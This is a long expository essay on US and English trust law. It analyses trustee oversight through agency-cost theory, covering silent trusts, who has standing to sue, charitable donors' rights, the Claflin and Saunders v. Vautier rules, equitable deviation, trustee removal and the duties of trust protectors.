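Settlors have long had wide freedom over the terms of their trusts, but according to an article by Best Lawyers, the common law required trustees to provide at least the information reasonably related to a beneficiary's interest in enforcing her rights. The Uniform Trust Code tried to turn that minimum into a precise rule. Under its original form, which the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111* followed closely, S could not remove T's duty to tell beneficiaries aged twenty-five or over that an irrevocable trust existed and that they could ask for reports, or her duty to answer a beneficiary's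 request for reports. S could therefore keep B2 uninformed until age twenty-five but not until thirty-five, and if a younger child heard of the trust, the child could request reports and T had to answer.

Few people liked the compromise. David English, who drafted the Code as its official reporter, described the settlor's power to limit disclosure as the most controversial issue in the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*, and said that the states vary greatly on it. Thirty-six states and jurisdictions had adopted some version of the Code by 2022, but a settlor cannot infer from adoption alone that a particular state allows or forbids silent trusts.

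Several states give the settlor more freedom than the original Code did. The Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* (2025), in force since May 2025, imposes the general duty to inform "except to the extent the terms of the trust provide otherwise". Wisconsin left out the two mandatory provisions, as Nelson explained in a handout for the state's lawyers, so a settlor there can modify the trustee's duty to report. Maine already let a settlor waive or modify notices and reports to qualified beneficiaries when the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Amend the Maine Uniform Trust Code* proposed changes to that rule. Hawaii seems to have been stricter. Testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature (2021) on the state's trust code bill listed the duty to account among the duties that a trust document cannot change.

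A silent trust weakens deterrence more than any other term S is likely to write, because T knows from S's instructions that B2 will not be checking T's conduct. B2's claims last a long time because the one-year limit does not start without a report. But a right to sue at thirty-five over a sale made when B2 was ten is worth little if T has died or gone bankrupt.

Sitkoff gives priority to the settlor's instructions, which seems to favor enforcing S's wish for silence. But S also gave T other instructions, and if nobody can see whether T follows them, the silence puts both S's plans and B2's capital at risk.

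S can avoid most of this conflict by naming someone else to read the reports, such as his sister. Under South Carolina's statute, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, a trustee satisfies her duties to inform and report by informing a beneficiary's representative, provided there is no conflict of interest. B2 doesn't learn about the money, but T still has to expect that an adult will go through the accounts. This seems clearly better than telling no one, as long as the sister can act on what she finds.

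### Why the beneficiaries hold the claim

Traditionally, only a beneficiary can sue the trustee of an irrevocable trust for breach. Courts reasoned that S had conveyed the property and had no further legal interest in it. Sitkoff gives an economic reason for the rule. B1 and B2 are the residual claimants, the people who receive what is left after the trust has paid its fixed obligations, so they bear the gain or loss from T's decisions and the cost of a foolish lawsuit. A stranger who could sue T would have much less reason to consider whether the case was worth bringing.

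That reasoning works best when there are few beneficiaries. Let *R* be the sum a successful lawsuit would recover for the trust, *w* the chance of winning, *c* the legal cost and *n* the number of beneficiaries with equal shares. A beneficiary who has to pay for the case alone will bring it only if

*wR*/*n* > *c*.

Suppose *R* is $200,000, *w* is 0.6 and *c* is $30,000. With two beneficiaries, each can expect $60,000 from the suit, so either would pay for it. With ten, each can expect only $12,000, so nobody sues, although the group could expect to gain $90,000 after costs. Each of the ten would prefer that another pay, which economists call free riding.

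Shareholders in a large company have far less reason to sue than the beneficiaries of a family trust. If the company recovers $20 million, somebody who owns one hundred-thousandth of it gains $200. The lawyer, who will collect a fee, often has the most to gain from a shareholder lawsuit, and neither the lawyer nor the nominal client has much reason to weigh the cost to the other shareholders. Sitkoff thinks this difference helps explain why fiduciary duties have worked better in family trusts than in companies.

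The advantage shrinks as a trust ages. If S had let his trust continue for later generations and each descendant had two children, his one child would have eight great-grandchildren. On the figures above, none of the eight would sue alone. Many states have relaxed the old limits on how long a trust can last, and English reports that trusts now last much longer than they used to. Sitkoff wondered whether such trusts would come to be governed more like companies. Commercial trusts often give their many investors voting rights and shares they can sell or redeem, which S's family does not have.

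### Who pays for the lawsuit

Free riding becomes less of a problem if the trust pays the legal fees. Section 1004 of the Code lets a court order a party's fees paid from the trust or by another party, as justice requires. If the trust pays the $30,000, each of the ten beneficiaries bears $3,000 of it and can expect $12,000 of the recovery, so any of them has reason to sue.

But the trust often pays T's lawyers as well. Suppose T has overcharged the family by $25,000 and each side's lawyers would cost $20,000. Even if B1 were certain to win, the trust would spend $40,000 to recover $25,000. T can therefore keep the money fairly safely unless the judge is likely to make her pay the costs herself. Courts have generally done that only for egregious conduct such as bad faith or fraud.

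Sitkoff concedes that the same rule can encourage bad lawsuits, because a quarrelsome beneficiary who hopes for fees from the trust is risking partly other people's money. Tritt complains that agency-cost theory dwells on what trustees may do to beneficiaries and neglects what beneficiaries may do to trustees, which Tritt calls "sharking". A beneficiary might threaten T with a groundless claim to extract a larger payment. T may give in even though she would win, since a lawsuit would take up her time and hurt her reputation, and the other beneficiaries would bear the loss. Tritt also expects beneficiaries to sue more readily if the law teaches them to regard the trust as their own, because people value things more when they think they own them.

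These costs are real, but they do not show that beneficiaries should lose the right to sue. In a family with two beneficiaries, both at least have their own money at stake, and a judge can refuse payment for a groundless case.

### Beneficiaries who cannot sue

Having few claimants does not help if none of them can act. The Colorado Bar Association's *Uniform Trust Code*, which gives the model text and official comments, confirms that beneficiaries can include children who are not yet born and people whom nobody can yet identify. Even an adult may be too ill or careless to read a report. S presumably chose a trust over an outright gift because he had some doubts about his family's judgment.

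The Code addresses this problem through representation, which allows one person to consent or receive notices for another. A parent can generally represent a young child if their interests do not conflict. English counts these provisions among the Code's greatest successes. They make it possible to settle a question that affects a grandchild before the grandchild is born.

Representation works less well when family members' interests conflict. Suppose B2 is six and T has been paying B1 more from the capital than S allowed. B2 has a good claim against T, but B1, who would normally act for her child, received the money. A court can appoint a guardian ad litem, someone who represents a child or an incapacitated person in a particular case. But somebody must first bring the matter to court, and Sitkoff adds that such guardians are often highly inflexible.

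Private organizations may fill part of the gap. Sitkoff mentioned one, Heirs, Inc., which aimed to help beneficiaries monitor their trustees. But a six-year-old cannot join such an organization, and an adult who does not know about the trust would have no reason to.

### Letting the settlor sue

One obvious remedy is to let the settlor sue. Suppose S had made the trust irrevocable while he was alive and then noticed that T was neglecting it. He would probably have been a better monitor than B1, since he chose the investments and knew what he wanted. Under the traditional rule, he could have complained to T but could not have sued.

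Langbein, who treats the trust as a deal between settlor and trustee, would reverse that rule. He believes most settlors would want to keep the right to enforce the deal, so the law should give it to them unless the trust's terms say otherwise.

Sitkoff tests the proposal against Easterbrook and Fischel's warning, from company law, that a manager who must serve two masters is answerable to neither, since she can defend almost any decision by saying it helped the other one. If both S and B1 could sue T, T might also become more timid about investing, just as reforms were trying to make trustees bolder.

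This objection is weaker for trusts than for companies. On Sitkoff's account, a trustee must do the best she can for the beneficiaries within limits the settlor set, so she already has to consider both the settlor and the beneficiaries. Sitkoff thinks whether the settlor should be able to sue depends on which claims he could bring, and on whether his approval of a decision would prevent a beneficiary from suing over it later. If the settlor could sue only to protect the beneficiaries, he would be enforcing the same interests as they do, but more alertly. If he could also enforce his own limits against their wishes, the law would be treating him as the trustee's primary principal, as Sitkoff's theory does.

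Whether S's approval should excuse T is a harder question. If a telephone call from S could excuse T for a bad sale, S would in effect have kept some control over property he had supposedly given away. A rule that let S complain about a sale but not excuse T for it would avoid this.

Sitkoff identifies two benefits of letting the settlor sue. The settlor could step in when the trustee mismanaged the portfolio and the beneficiaries were too young, inattentive or divided to act. He could also stop the trustee and the beneficiaries from agreeing to ignore his instructions.

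### Side deals

The second benefit matters more for Sitkoff's theory, because it concerns a breach that the beneficiaries want. Suppose S wrote that the capital must stay in the trust until B1 dies. B1 and B2, both competent adults, would rather divide the million dollars now, so they offer T $50,000 to hand it over.

T would be breaking the terms of the trust. But according to Sitkoff, the deal raises no problem of loyalty or impartiality, because both beneficiaries agreed to it. No one will sue, because the only people with standing asked for the breach. Reporting to the beneficiaries doesn't help, because they already know about the breach.

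The economic case for giving beneficiaries the right to sue therefore applies to only half of T's job. B1 and B2 have a reason to sue when T manages the portfolio badly, because they lose money, but they may gain when she ignores a restriction that S imposed on them. Giving them the sole right to sue does a fair amount to control the managerial agency problem, the risk that T will manage the property badly or selfishly. It does much less to control the temporal agency problem, the risk that T will depart from S's wishes once he can no longer check.

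T's fee gives S some protection. At 1% of the assets, she earns $10,000 a year, which she would lose by closing the trust. At a 5% discount rate, twenty more years of fees are worth about $125,000 today, so $50,000 may not tempt her unless the work is a burden. The fee doesn't protect S if the deal leaves the trust in place. Suppose S allowed B2 to receive capital early only for education, and B1 and B2 ask T to pay for a sports car. If she agrees, she keeps most of her fee and pleases the only people who could sue her. Tritt points out that she will be even more willing to agree if the beneficiaries can easily replace her.

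### Tax and other objections

Sitkoff warns against inferring that settlors do not want a right to sue from the fact that they rarely reserve one, because tax rules discourage it. To have standing, a settlor would have had to keep some beneficial interest in the trust, and federal estate tax could then have treated the property as though the settlor still owned it at death. Few settlors would accept that for the sake of a lawsuit they might never bring. Sitkoff takes the growing use of trust protectors, third parties whom settlors appoint to hold powers over a trust, as a sign that settlors value enforcement when it comes without a tax penalty.

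There may be ways around the obstacle. Sitkoff reports a suggestion that a narrow power to enforce state fiduciary law might not count as keeping a string on the property. Some decisions also indicated that S could keep a power to replace the trustee without incurring the tax. The obstacle also affects fewer families now. The federal exemption was $1.5 million when Sitkoff wrote in 2004 and is $15 million for people who die in 2026, so an estate consisting mainly of S's $1 million would owe no federal estate tax either way.

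Tritt accepts that settlor standing might reduce agency costs but considers it impractical, partly because of tax again. Settlors create irrevocable trusts during their lives largely to save tax and protect property from creditors, and both depend on their really giving the property up. If S had a right to sue, his creditors might be able to argue that he had kept an interest they could reach. Tritt also worries that if the right were automatic, unsophisticated settlors might not know to opt out and could lose the benefits for which they created the trust.

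Tritt also objects that the theory is inconsistent. Sitkoff defends settlor standing partly by arguing that beneficiaries may be feckless or incompetent, yet he also sees merit in giving them more power to change a trust or remove its trustee. The two positions are compatible if some beneficiaries are capable and others are not, but a general rule has to apply to both kinds. Tritt is right that someone who doubts B1's judgment when she fails to sue should not fully trust it when she asks for a new trustee.

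The most serious limit on the proposal is its scope. Tritt notes that it would help only with irrevocable trusts that settlors create during their lifetimes, and only while those settlors are alive. A settlor who can still revoke the trust does not need the right to sue, and a trust created by will could never benefit from it because its settlor is already dead. In the running example, S's right to sue would have ended when he died, which is also when he lost every other way to watch T. His existing right under the Uniform Trust Code to ask a court to remove the trustee would have ended then too. Settlor standing is a sensible supplement where the tax risk is small, but it cannot protect S's wishes for most of the life of his trust.

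### When there is no beneficiary to sue

A charitable trust doesn't even have beneficiaries like B1 and B2. Suppose S had left his million dollars to relieve poverty in his home town. A poor family that receives $2,000 from T is not a beneficiary under the Code, because the trust exists for the community at large. If T wastes the money, perhaps the only people who lose personally are those who would have received a grant, and they will never know it.

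If a charitable trust names a particular charity to receive the money, that charity has the rights of a qualified beneficiary even though it is not technically a beneficiary, according to the official comments reproduced by the Colorado Bar Association. It can demand reports and has a clear reason to read them. For other charitable trusts, the law traditionally relied on the state's attorney general and a few people who had a special interest in the trust. The attorney general represents the public, but has many other duties and usually few lawyers to spare for charities.

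Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code also lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The drafters concluded that the settlor often has the greatest practical interest in enforcement, and sometimes the only one. The Code does not give S this right as the settlor of a family trust. This difference fits Sitkoff's economic argument, because a family trust has residual claimants who can sue and a charitable trust usually does not.

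However, many charitable donors do not create a trust. They give money to a university or hospital, which is normally a corporation, and attach conditions to the gift. Section 405(c) does not cover these donors, and two leading decisions on such gifts reached opposite results.

In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that a donor who had not reserved a right to enforce a gift had no standing to do so, and it left the matter to the attorney general. The foundation had given the university money for scholarships in medical-related education. The university later closed its nursing school, and the foundation alleged that the money had gone into general funds. Connecticut's version of a uniform act on charitable funds let a donor release a restriction on a gift, and the court rejected the foundation's argument that a donor must therefore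 be able to enforce one as well.

*Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001) concerned a promise of $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center in New York. After the donor, R. Brinkley Smithers, died in 1994, the hospital announced that it would sell the center's building. His widow demanded financial records, and the hospital eventually disclosed that it had been moving money from the endowment into its general funds. It returned nearly $5 million. The attorney general settled with the hospital, but the widow thought the settlement inadequate and sued on behalf of her husband's estate. A New York appeals court let her proceed, reasoning that a donor is better placed than the attorney general to watch over his own gift.

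The facts of *Smithers* support the court's reasoning. The misuse came to light because one person cared enough to keep asking for the accounts, and she could hardly have had as much influence if the hospital had known she could never sue. The attorney general's settlement also shows that a public official may reasonably accept a compromise the donor would have refused, because what is best for the hospital's patients in general may differ from what Smithers paid for.

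The case for the Connecticut rule is that a charity must be able to adapt without fighting every dissatisfied donor. Without it, a university with five thousand restricted gifts would face five thousand potential plaintiffs, and later their executors. A donor who keeps too much control may also not have made a complete gift for tax purposes. But the Connecticut court left room for a donor to openly reserve the right to enforce a gift's restrictions, and that seems a reasonable compromise for a large gift. The university can then decide whether to accept the money on those terms.

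Legislatures have not settled the conflict. A 2006 uniform act on managing charitable funds, which almost every state has adopted, did not give donors a general right to sue. Kansas's 2023 Donor Intent Protection Act, however, lets donors sue over breaches of restrictions on endowment gifts. As of 2026, a donor's right to sue therefore still depends on the state, whether the gift is a trust, and what the gift agreement says.

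### Hiring a monitor

Even a generous standing rule depends on a donor or widow who is alive and willing to sue. Geoffrey Manne proposed a more durable arrangement in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* (1999). He blamed weak oversight of nonprofits on strict standing rules combined with very high agency costs, but he rejected the usual remedy of letting more people sue. Instead, a charity or its founder would contract with an independent, for-profit firm to monitor the managers and, if necessary, sue to enforce the charity's charter and the managers' fiduciary duties.

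Such a firm would have skills that most donors lack, and it would not die with the founder. Manne expected competition to keep it honest, because a firm that ignored obvious theft or sued over trifles would lose customers. He therefore thought the arrangement would avoid both frivolous lawsuits and the political bias of an attorney general, who may prefer cases that attract votes.

A monitor could be too expensive for small charities. If one charged $15,000 a year to watch S's million-dollar fund, it would have to prevent annual losses of at least 1.5% of the fund to justify its fee. A firm that watched hundreds of similar charities could presumably charge much less.

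It is also unclear who would choose the monitoring firm after the founder's death. If the charity's managers can dismiss the firm, it has a reason to overlook their mistakes in order to keep the contract. If nobody can dismiss it, the firm can collect its fee while doing very little, so someone would have to monitor the firm too. The founder could let a second organization decide whether to renew the contract, such as another charity that would receive the money if the first one broke the terms. That charity would gain financially from finding a breach, which would make it alert, though perhaps too eager to sue.

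## Changing the terms and replacing the trustee

A monitor can only compare what T does with what the terms of the trust require. Suppose the terms forbid any payment of capital while B1 is alive. T would commit a breach by paying B1 $100,000 from capital tomorrow, and the monitor could object. But if someone with the power to delete that clause does so tonight, the same payment is lawful.

Beneficiaries in Florida met a version of this problem in *Minassian v. Rachins* (2014). They were suing the trustee of a family trust for an accounting and for breach of duty. During the lawsuit, the trustee used a power in the trust's terms to appoint a trust protector with authority to modify the trust, and the protector's changes hurt the beneficiaries' case. The appeals court upheld the changes because it thought they reflected what the settlor had meant. The court may have been right, but the beneficiaries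 had to finish their lawsuit under terms that had changed after they sued.

A power to dismiss the trustee can have much the same effect, since a trustee who fears dismissal may interpret the terms to suit whoever can dismiss her. So a lot depends on who holds these two powers once S is dead.

### Ending a trust early

In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father left property in trust for his son, who was to receive $10,000 at twenty-one, another $10,000 at twenty-five and the rest at thirty. The son was the only beneficiary. After he turned twenty-one he asked for all of it, but the Massachusetts court refused.

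Under the *Claflin* doctrine, beneficiaries cannot end a trust without the settlor's consent if that would defeat one of its material purposes. The doctrine also covers changes to the terms, because beneficiaries who could end a trust could put the money into a new one with terms they preferred. A dead settlor cannot consent, and Sitkoff reports that courts readily find a material purpose. In *In re Estate of Brown* (1987), for example, the Vermont Supreme Court refused to end a trust because the settlor had meant to give the beneficiaries an income for life.

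Sitkoff reads the *Claflin* doctrine as a way to keep T aligned with S. If B1 and B2 could dissolve the trust whenever they both agreed, T would have to please them or lose her position, whatever S had written. Under *Claflin*, she can refuse them and keep following his plan.

He also argues that the doctrine helps beneficiaries as a class, because people are more willing to put money in trust if they know the trust will last. Whether it does depends on how many settlors a looser rule would deter and how much waste it would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hundred settlors would each give $1 million under the strict rule and that 10% of the money is wasted because the trustees are so secure. The beneficiaries end up with $90 million. If beneficiaries could end their trusts at will, the waste might fall to 4%, but some settlors would keep their money. If ten did, the beneficiaries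 would receive 90 × $960,000 = $86.4 million and be worse off as a group. If only three did, they would receive about $93 million and be better off.

Sitkoff concedes that he is assuming a looser rule would reduce total giving. He defends the assumption by arguing that other ways to make a gift are imperfect substitutes for a trust, but he has no figures for how many settlors such a rule would deter.

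Rigidity also helps with what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. If B2 expects S to help in any emergency, B2 may take more risks, and S may find it hard to refuse when one occurs. A trust that nobody can easily change lets S commit in advance to a fixed amount of help.

The drawback of the doctrine is that it entrenches T. Suppose B1 and B2 are competent adults who could run the portfolio themselves for $500 a year, while T charges $10,000. Closing the trust would save them $9,500 a year, but they cannot close it without T's consent. T would lose her fee, so she has an obvious reason to refuse.

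One reply is that S chose this arrangement when he chose a trust over an outright gift. But many settlors create only one trust and may not know they could have written a more flexible one. Sitkoff suggests that their advisers may fail to tell them, which would be a separate agency problem between S and his lawyer.

### The English rule

English law reached the opposite result on very similar facts. In *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), a man had left stock in trust for a boy named Vautier, to accumulate until Vautier turned twenty-five. Vautier asked for it at twenty-one, and the court gave it to him. Under the rule named after the case, beneficiaries can together end a trust over the trustee's objection if they are all identifiable adults.

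A well-advised settlor could avoid that rule by leaving something to a person who could not consent, such as an unborn grandchild. The Variation of Trusts Act 1958 removed most of this protection by allowing a judge to consent for children, unborn people and others who cannot consent for themselves. English courts give little weight to what the settlor would have wanted. In *Goulding v. James* (1997), the Court of Appeal described the beneficiaries' right to "overbear and defeat" the settlor's intention.

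In Sitkoff's terms, English law gives up much of S's protection against departures from his wishes to reduce the risk that T will manage the property badly. Sitkoff objects mainly that the English approach is mandatory. An American settlor who likes the English rule can write terms that let B1 and B2 end the trust whenever they agree, but an English settlor cannot opt for *Claflin*.

That complaint is persuasive if S is T's primary principal, as Sitkoff holds. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the money belongs to B1 and B2 once S is dead, because on that view S has no claim to a say. The disagreement is mostly about who owns the property, so estimating agency costs cannot settle it.

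### Estimating what the settlor would have wanted

American courts have a third option, equitable deviation, which allows a judge to depart from the settlor's words to serve the settlor's purposes. The classic example is a 1931 New York case about the estate of Joseph Pulitzer, the newspaper publisher. Pulitzer had left shares in his newspaper company in trust and forbidden the trustees to sell them. The papers later lost so much money that keeping the shares threatened the fund meant to support his family, and the court allowed a sale.

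Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code extends this power beyond investments. A court may change even the terms that determine who gets what if the settlor did not anticipate the current circumstances and a change would further the purposes of the trust. The court must follow what the settlor would probably have intended, as far as is practical.

Sitkoff illustrates the point with a hypothetical in which B2 is disabled in an accident several years after S's death and needs care that costs $40,000 a year. B2's mother, B1, has meanwhile started a business that earns her $500,000 a year. S's terms still give B1 the whole $50,000 of trust income for life and B2 nothing until B1 dies. B1 has quarrelled with B2 and refuses to pay for the care. T cannot redirect the income to B2 on her own authority, because even her duty of impartiality operates within S's terms.

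B2 can ask a court to change the terms. The judge will first ask whether S foresaw something like this. If S wrote that B1 should have the income "however rich she becomes and whatever happens to my child", the request will probably fail. Otherwise, the judge has to infer S's purposes. S presumably gave B1 the income because he expected her to need it, and made B2 wait because he expected B2 to be able to work. Both expectations have proved wrong.

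The judge must then choose a remedy. She could send $40,000 of the annual income to B2 and leave $10,000 for B1. Or she could release some capital early, which would cost B1 much less at first, because each payment of $40,000 reduces B1's income by $2,000 a year if the trust earns 5%. But after ten such payments, B1's income would be $20,000 a year lower, and B2 would have $400,000 less to inherit. S's letters, or the way he treated B2 during his lifetime, might help the judge choose between these plans.

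Sitkoff calls the result a substituted judgment. The judge favors B2 because she believes that S would have done so, and B2's need matters only as evidence of that. The doctrine is therefore compatible with treating S as the primary principal, even though one beneficiary gets what they wanted. Still, B1 loses income that S promised her in writing, because a judge has estimated what S would have written instead.

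Older decisions were less willing to change a trust's terms. In *In re Stuchell* (1990), an Oregon court rejected a change that would have let a disabled beneficiary stay eligible for public assistance, because the change would only benefit the beneficiaries. Under section 412, a judge would ask whether the settlor would have wanted them to have that benefit, and few parents would want their child to lose public support.

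Tax changes are an easier case. If Congress creates a new tax saving after S dies, he would almost certainly have wanted his family to have it, unless he had deliberately accepted higher taxes to keep more control. Courts also correct drafting mistakes, which is called reformation. For this, a judge looks for evidence of what S actually intended when he signed, whereas deviation requires estimating what he would have intended in a situation he never considered.

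### When the settlor wanted something besides money

A judge making such estimates may wrongly assume that S cared mainly about money. Tritt makes a related criticism of agency-cost theory as a whole. He gives the example of an ardent environmentalist who tells her trustee to make only socially responsible investments, knowing that the returns may be lower. Tritt thinks the theory would not indulge this preference. He also expects that the theory could lead a court to invalidate a clause like the one in *In re Estate of Feinberg* (2009), an Illinois case about a man who disinherited descendants who married outside the Jewish faith.

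This seems an unfair reading of Sitkoff, because he puts the settlor's instructions first. Section 412 would not help the environmentalist's family escape her instructions either if returns were merely disappointing, because she anticipated that.

But Tritt's worry is reasonable when the facts are less clear. Suppose the permitted investments lose half their value in ten years. The settlor expected a sacrifice, though perhaps not one of this size, and her descendants will tell the judge that she cared more about them than about forests. She is not there to contradict them, and a judge can measure the financial loss far more easily than the value she placed on her cause.

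### Mistakes that grow with time

A strict rule leaves the family stuck with terms that S would have changed, while under a flexible rule a judge may change terms that S would have kept, or make the wrong changes.

A simple model allows a comparison. Let *q* be the probability that S would by now have wanted different terms, and *L* the loss if the trust runs on the wrong ones. If nobody can change the terms, the expected loss is *qL*. If a judge can, let *e* be the probability that she reaches the wrong answer and *k* the cost of the hearing. The expected loss is then *eL* + *k*, so flexibility is better only if

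*e* < *q* − *k*/*L*.

Suppose *L* is $200,000 and *k* is $10,000. Ten years after S's death, his plan is probably still sound, so let *q* be 0.1. People who knew him can testify, so let *e* be 0.1 as well. The strict rule costs $20,000 on average and the flexible one $30,000. Eighty years after his death, *q* might be 0.6 and *e* might be 0.3. The strict rule then costs $120,000 on average and the flexible one $70,000.

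The numbers are invented, but both kinds of error should grow over time. Tax law, medicine and the family change over eighty years in ways that S could not have planned for, which raises *q*. Everyone who knew him dies, and the judge has to guess how he would have treated great-grandchildren he never met, which raises *e*. In this example, the flexible rule remains better in the eightieth year unless the judge is wrong more than 55% of the time. That standard is harder to meet than it may sound, because she is choosing among many possible plans and can choose the wrong one even when she is right that S would have wanted a change.

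The law used to keep most family trusts from getting that old. The traditional rule against perpetuities required every interest in a trust to be certain to vest or fail within twenty-one years of the death of someone alive when the trust took effect. If that person was a newborn who lived to eighty-five, the limit was 106 years. The rule itself limited only how long the property's eventual ownership could remain uncertain, but in practice it also limited how long families kept property in trust.

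Many states have since abolished the rule or allowed periods of several hundred years. Sitkoff noted this trend in 2004 and expected it to expose trustees and families to more circumstances that settlors had not anticipated. Such circumstances strengthen the case for letting somebody change old terms, but the longer a trust lasts, the harder it is to know what its settlor would have wanted.

### Removing the trustee

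Suppose B1 and B2 are content with S's terms but want a better trustee. Traditionally, a court would remove a trustee for dishonesty or a serious breach of trust, but not necessarily for a smaller breach, and not for a simple disagreement. Courts were even more reluctant to remove a trustee whom S had chosen himself. If he had known about a problem when he chose her, for instance that she and B1 disliked each other, the court would disregard that problem unless she was entirely unfit to serve.

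This high threshold made sense when the typical trustee was an uncle who held the family farm. He had few tasks, and the family could see whether he was doing them, so easier removal would have prevented little shirking. S had also picked him for his knowledge of the family and his loyalty to S's wishes, which a replacement might lack. If beneficiaries could have dismissed him easily, S might not have created the trust.

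These reasons are weaker when a bank manages a portfolio, because B1 cannot observe the bank's effort and S may never have met the person who now handles the account. Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code accordingly gives courts more grounds for removal. A court may remove a trustee who persistently fails to administer the trust effectively, if removal best serves the beneficiaries. It may also remove a trustee after a substantial change of circumstances or at the request of all the qualified beneficiaries, provided that removal best serves all the beneficiaries and does not conflict with a material purpose of the trust, and that a suitable successor is available.

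The word "persistently" matters because of hidden action. On the odds used earlier, a single bad year raised the probability that T is lazy only to about 63%. Seven bad years out of ten raise it to about 93%. B1 may still be unable to identify any one decision careless enough to justify a surcharge. This pattern is better evidence for removal than for a surcharge, and acting on it seems fair because T would lose her future fees but would not have to pay for ten years of losses.

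Sitkoff thinks the case for easier removal is strongest when the trustee is a large institution. S may have had good reason to trust a particular uncle, but one big bank is unlikely to understand S's wishes better than another, especially after a merger or a change of account managers. Banks now compete for trusts mainly when settlors choose a trustee. If families could move a trust later, a bank would also have to compete to keep it.

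Sitkoff draws some support from research on companies, where economists have found that shareholders do worse when takeover defenses protect the board. The comparison is imperfect because shareholders mostly want the same thing from their directors, whereas B1, B2 and S all wanted different things from T. If B1 could replace trustees freely, she might keep replacing them until she found one who bought only high-yielding bonds. Sitkoff acknowledges that easier removal would put more strain on the duties that protect future beneficiaries. Section 706 reduces this risk by leaving the decision to a judge, who must consider all the beneficiaries.

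According to Sitkoff, anecdotal evidence suggests that settlors regularly override the default rule and make the trustee easier to replace, often by letting the beneficiaries choose a successor who must be independent of them. Under such a term, B1 cannot appoint her brother, but she can still look for an independent trustee known for granting beneficiaries' requests.

### A monitor who can outlive the settlor

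S can also give the power of removal to someone outside the family. Suppose he names an old friend, P, as trust protector. P can replace T, approve changes to the terms if tax law or the family's needs change, and make other decisions that S would have made if he were alive. T then has to consider that someone who knew S can dismiss her, even if B1 and B2 are happy for her to ignore his instructions.

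American settlors had long used trust advisers to take over some of a trustee's duties. *Trust Protectors* (Huber, 2017) recounts that protectors became more popular from the 1980s. They first served as a check on foreign trustees. A settlor who wanted to protect assets from creditors had to appoint a trustee in an offshore jurisdiction, often a stranger, and wanted somebody he trusted to monitor that trustee.

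Unlike a settlor's right to sue, a protector's office can continue after the settlor's death and carries no tax penalty. The settlor can also choose a protector for loyalty alone. A friend who knows nothing about bonds would make a poor trustee, but he may be a good judge of whether the trustee is ignoring the settlor's wishes.

P will eventually die, so S can let P choose his own successor. Sitkoff admits that the connection to S grows weaker with each appointment. P knew S for forty years, but the next protector may have met S only twice, and by the third appointment the protector may know no more about S than a judge would.

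Adding P also creates a new agency problem, because S and the beneficiaries now depend on him as well as on T. P is often unpaid, so he reads T's reports on his own time and gains nothing if he catches a mistake. He might also misuse his position, for instance by threatening to dismiss T unless she hires his son as the trust's accountant. Sitkoff expects protectors to reduce agency costs on balance. This is plausible when P is conscientious, but nobody had measured protectors' conduct when Sitkoff made this prediction.

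### What the protector owes, and to whom

The law professor Stewart Sterk wrote about this new agency problem in the Cardozo Law Review's symposium issue *Trust Law in the 21st Century*. He asked whether protectors owe enforceable duties to the beneficiaries or to anyone else, and how a protector's powers affect the trustee's responsibilities. He thought the answers might depend on why the settlor appointed a protector and which powers the settlor gave the protector. "Who Will Watch the Watchmen?" is Gregory Alexander's reply to Sterk.

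The answer to the first question affects how P should respond if B1 and B2 ask him to delete a restriction that S cared about. If P's only duty is to promote the beneficiaries' welfare, he should perhaps agree. If he must also respect S's purposes, he should probably refuse. If he owes no duty to anyone, he can sell his consent to the highest bidder.

Ausness's *When Is a Trust Protector a Fiduciary?* reports that state laws on trust protectors conflicted and that some states did not explicitly recognize protectors. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) is a model statute meant to make the law in this area more consistent. It uses the term "trust director" for anyone who holds a power over the trust but is not a serving trustee, whatever the trust document calls that person. A trustee subject to such a power is a "directed trustee".

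Under section 8 of the Act, a trust director has the same fiduciary duty as a trustee in a like position and under similar circumstances. In *Making Directed Trusts Work*, Morley and Sitkoff (2018) explain the principle as applying the law of trusteeship to whoever holds a trustee's powers. Sitkoff chaired the committee that drafted the Act and Morley was its reporter, so they know the Act well but are not neutral.

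If P can tell T what to buy, P must therefore be as loyal and careful in doing so as T would have to be. S can relax P's duties only as far as S could relax a trustee's. B1 and B2 can sue P for breaching those duties, so under the Act the answer to Sterk's question is that P owes them to the beneficiaries, within the terms and purposes that S set.

The official comments accompanying the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019) list amending the trust's terms as an example of a power of direction, so a protector who deletes a restriction to please B1 would have to defend his decision as a loyal and prudent use of that power. The act also limits a director's power to release a trustee from liability for a breach, which is another way to escape the terms after the event. The release has no effect if the trustee's misconduct was willful, if she obtained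 it improperly, or if the director did not know the material facts.

The same logic applies when beneficiaries hold the power. In *Vena v. Vena* (2008), an Illinois court refused to enforce a clause that let a majority of the beneficiaries release the trustee from liability, because the minority would have had no remedy if the majority abused that power. Under the Act, the clause could be enforced, but the majority would owe the minority the duties of trust directors.

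However, section 5 excludes the power to appoint or remove a trustee from the Act, even when a protector holds it. If that is the only power S gave P, then P is not a trust director and owes no fiduciary duty under the Act. Morley and Sitkoff add that P does not have to show cause to remove a trustee unless the terms of the trust require it. The drafters excluded this power because lawyers had been writing removal clauses long before directed trusts became common.

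The exception leaves a gap in the protection of S's wishes. T would be liable to the beneficiaries if she gave P's son a contract that the trust did not need, and a court might well find some way to punish P for demanding it. But the demand is effective because P can dismiss T, and the Act imposes no duty on P's use of that power.

A similar exception applies to the power to decide who receives trust property. Unless the terms indicate otherwise, the Act treats this as a power of appointment, which the holder may exercise as he pleases within its limits. If S wants P to choose among the grandchildren as a fiduciary, the terms should say so.

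Some states let settlors go further and remove a director's duties altogether. In Delaware, a trust's terms may say that a director is not a fiduciary, and in 2017 a court there dismissed a complaint against a director because of such a clause. A Delaware trustee who follows a director's orders must still avoid willful misconduct, so the statute, read literally, can hold the trustee who carries out a decision to a stricter duty than the director who made it.

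### The trustee who takes orders

Sterk's second question was how a protector's powers affect the trustee's responsibilities. Suppose a protector has power over the investments and orders the trustee to sell shares worth $200,000 to the protector's wife for $120,000. The protector has plainly broken his duty, but the trustee holds title to the shares and has to sign the transfer.

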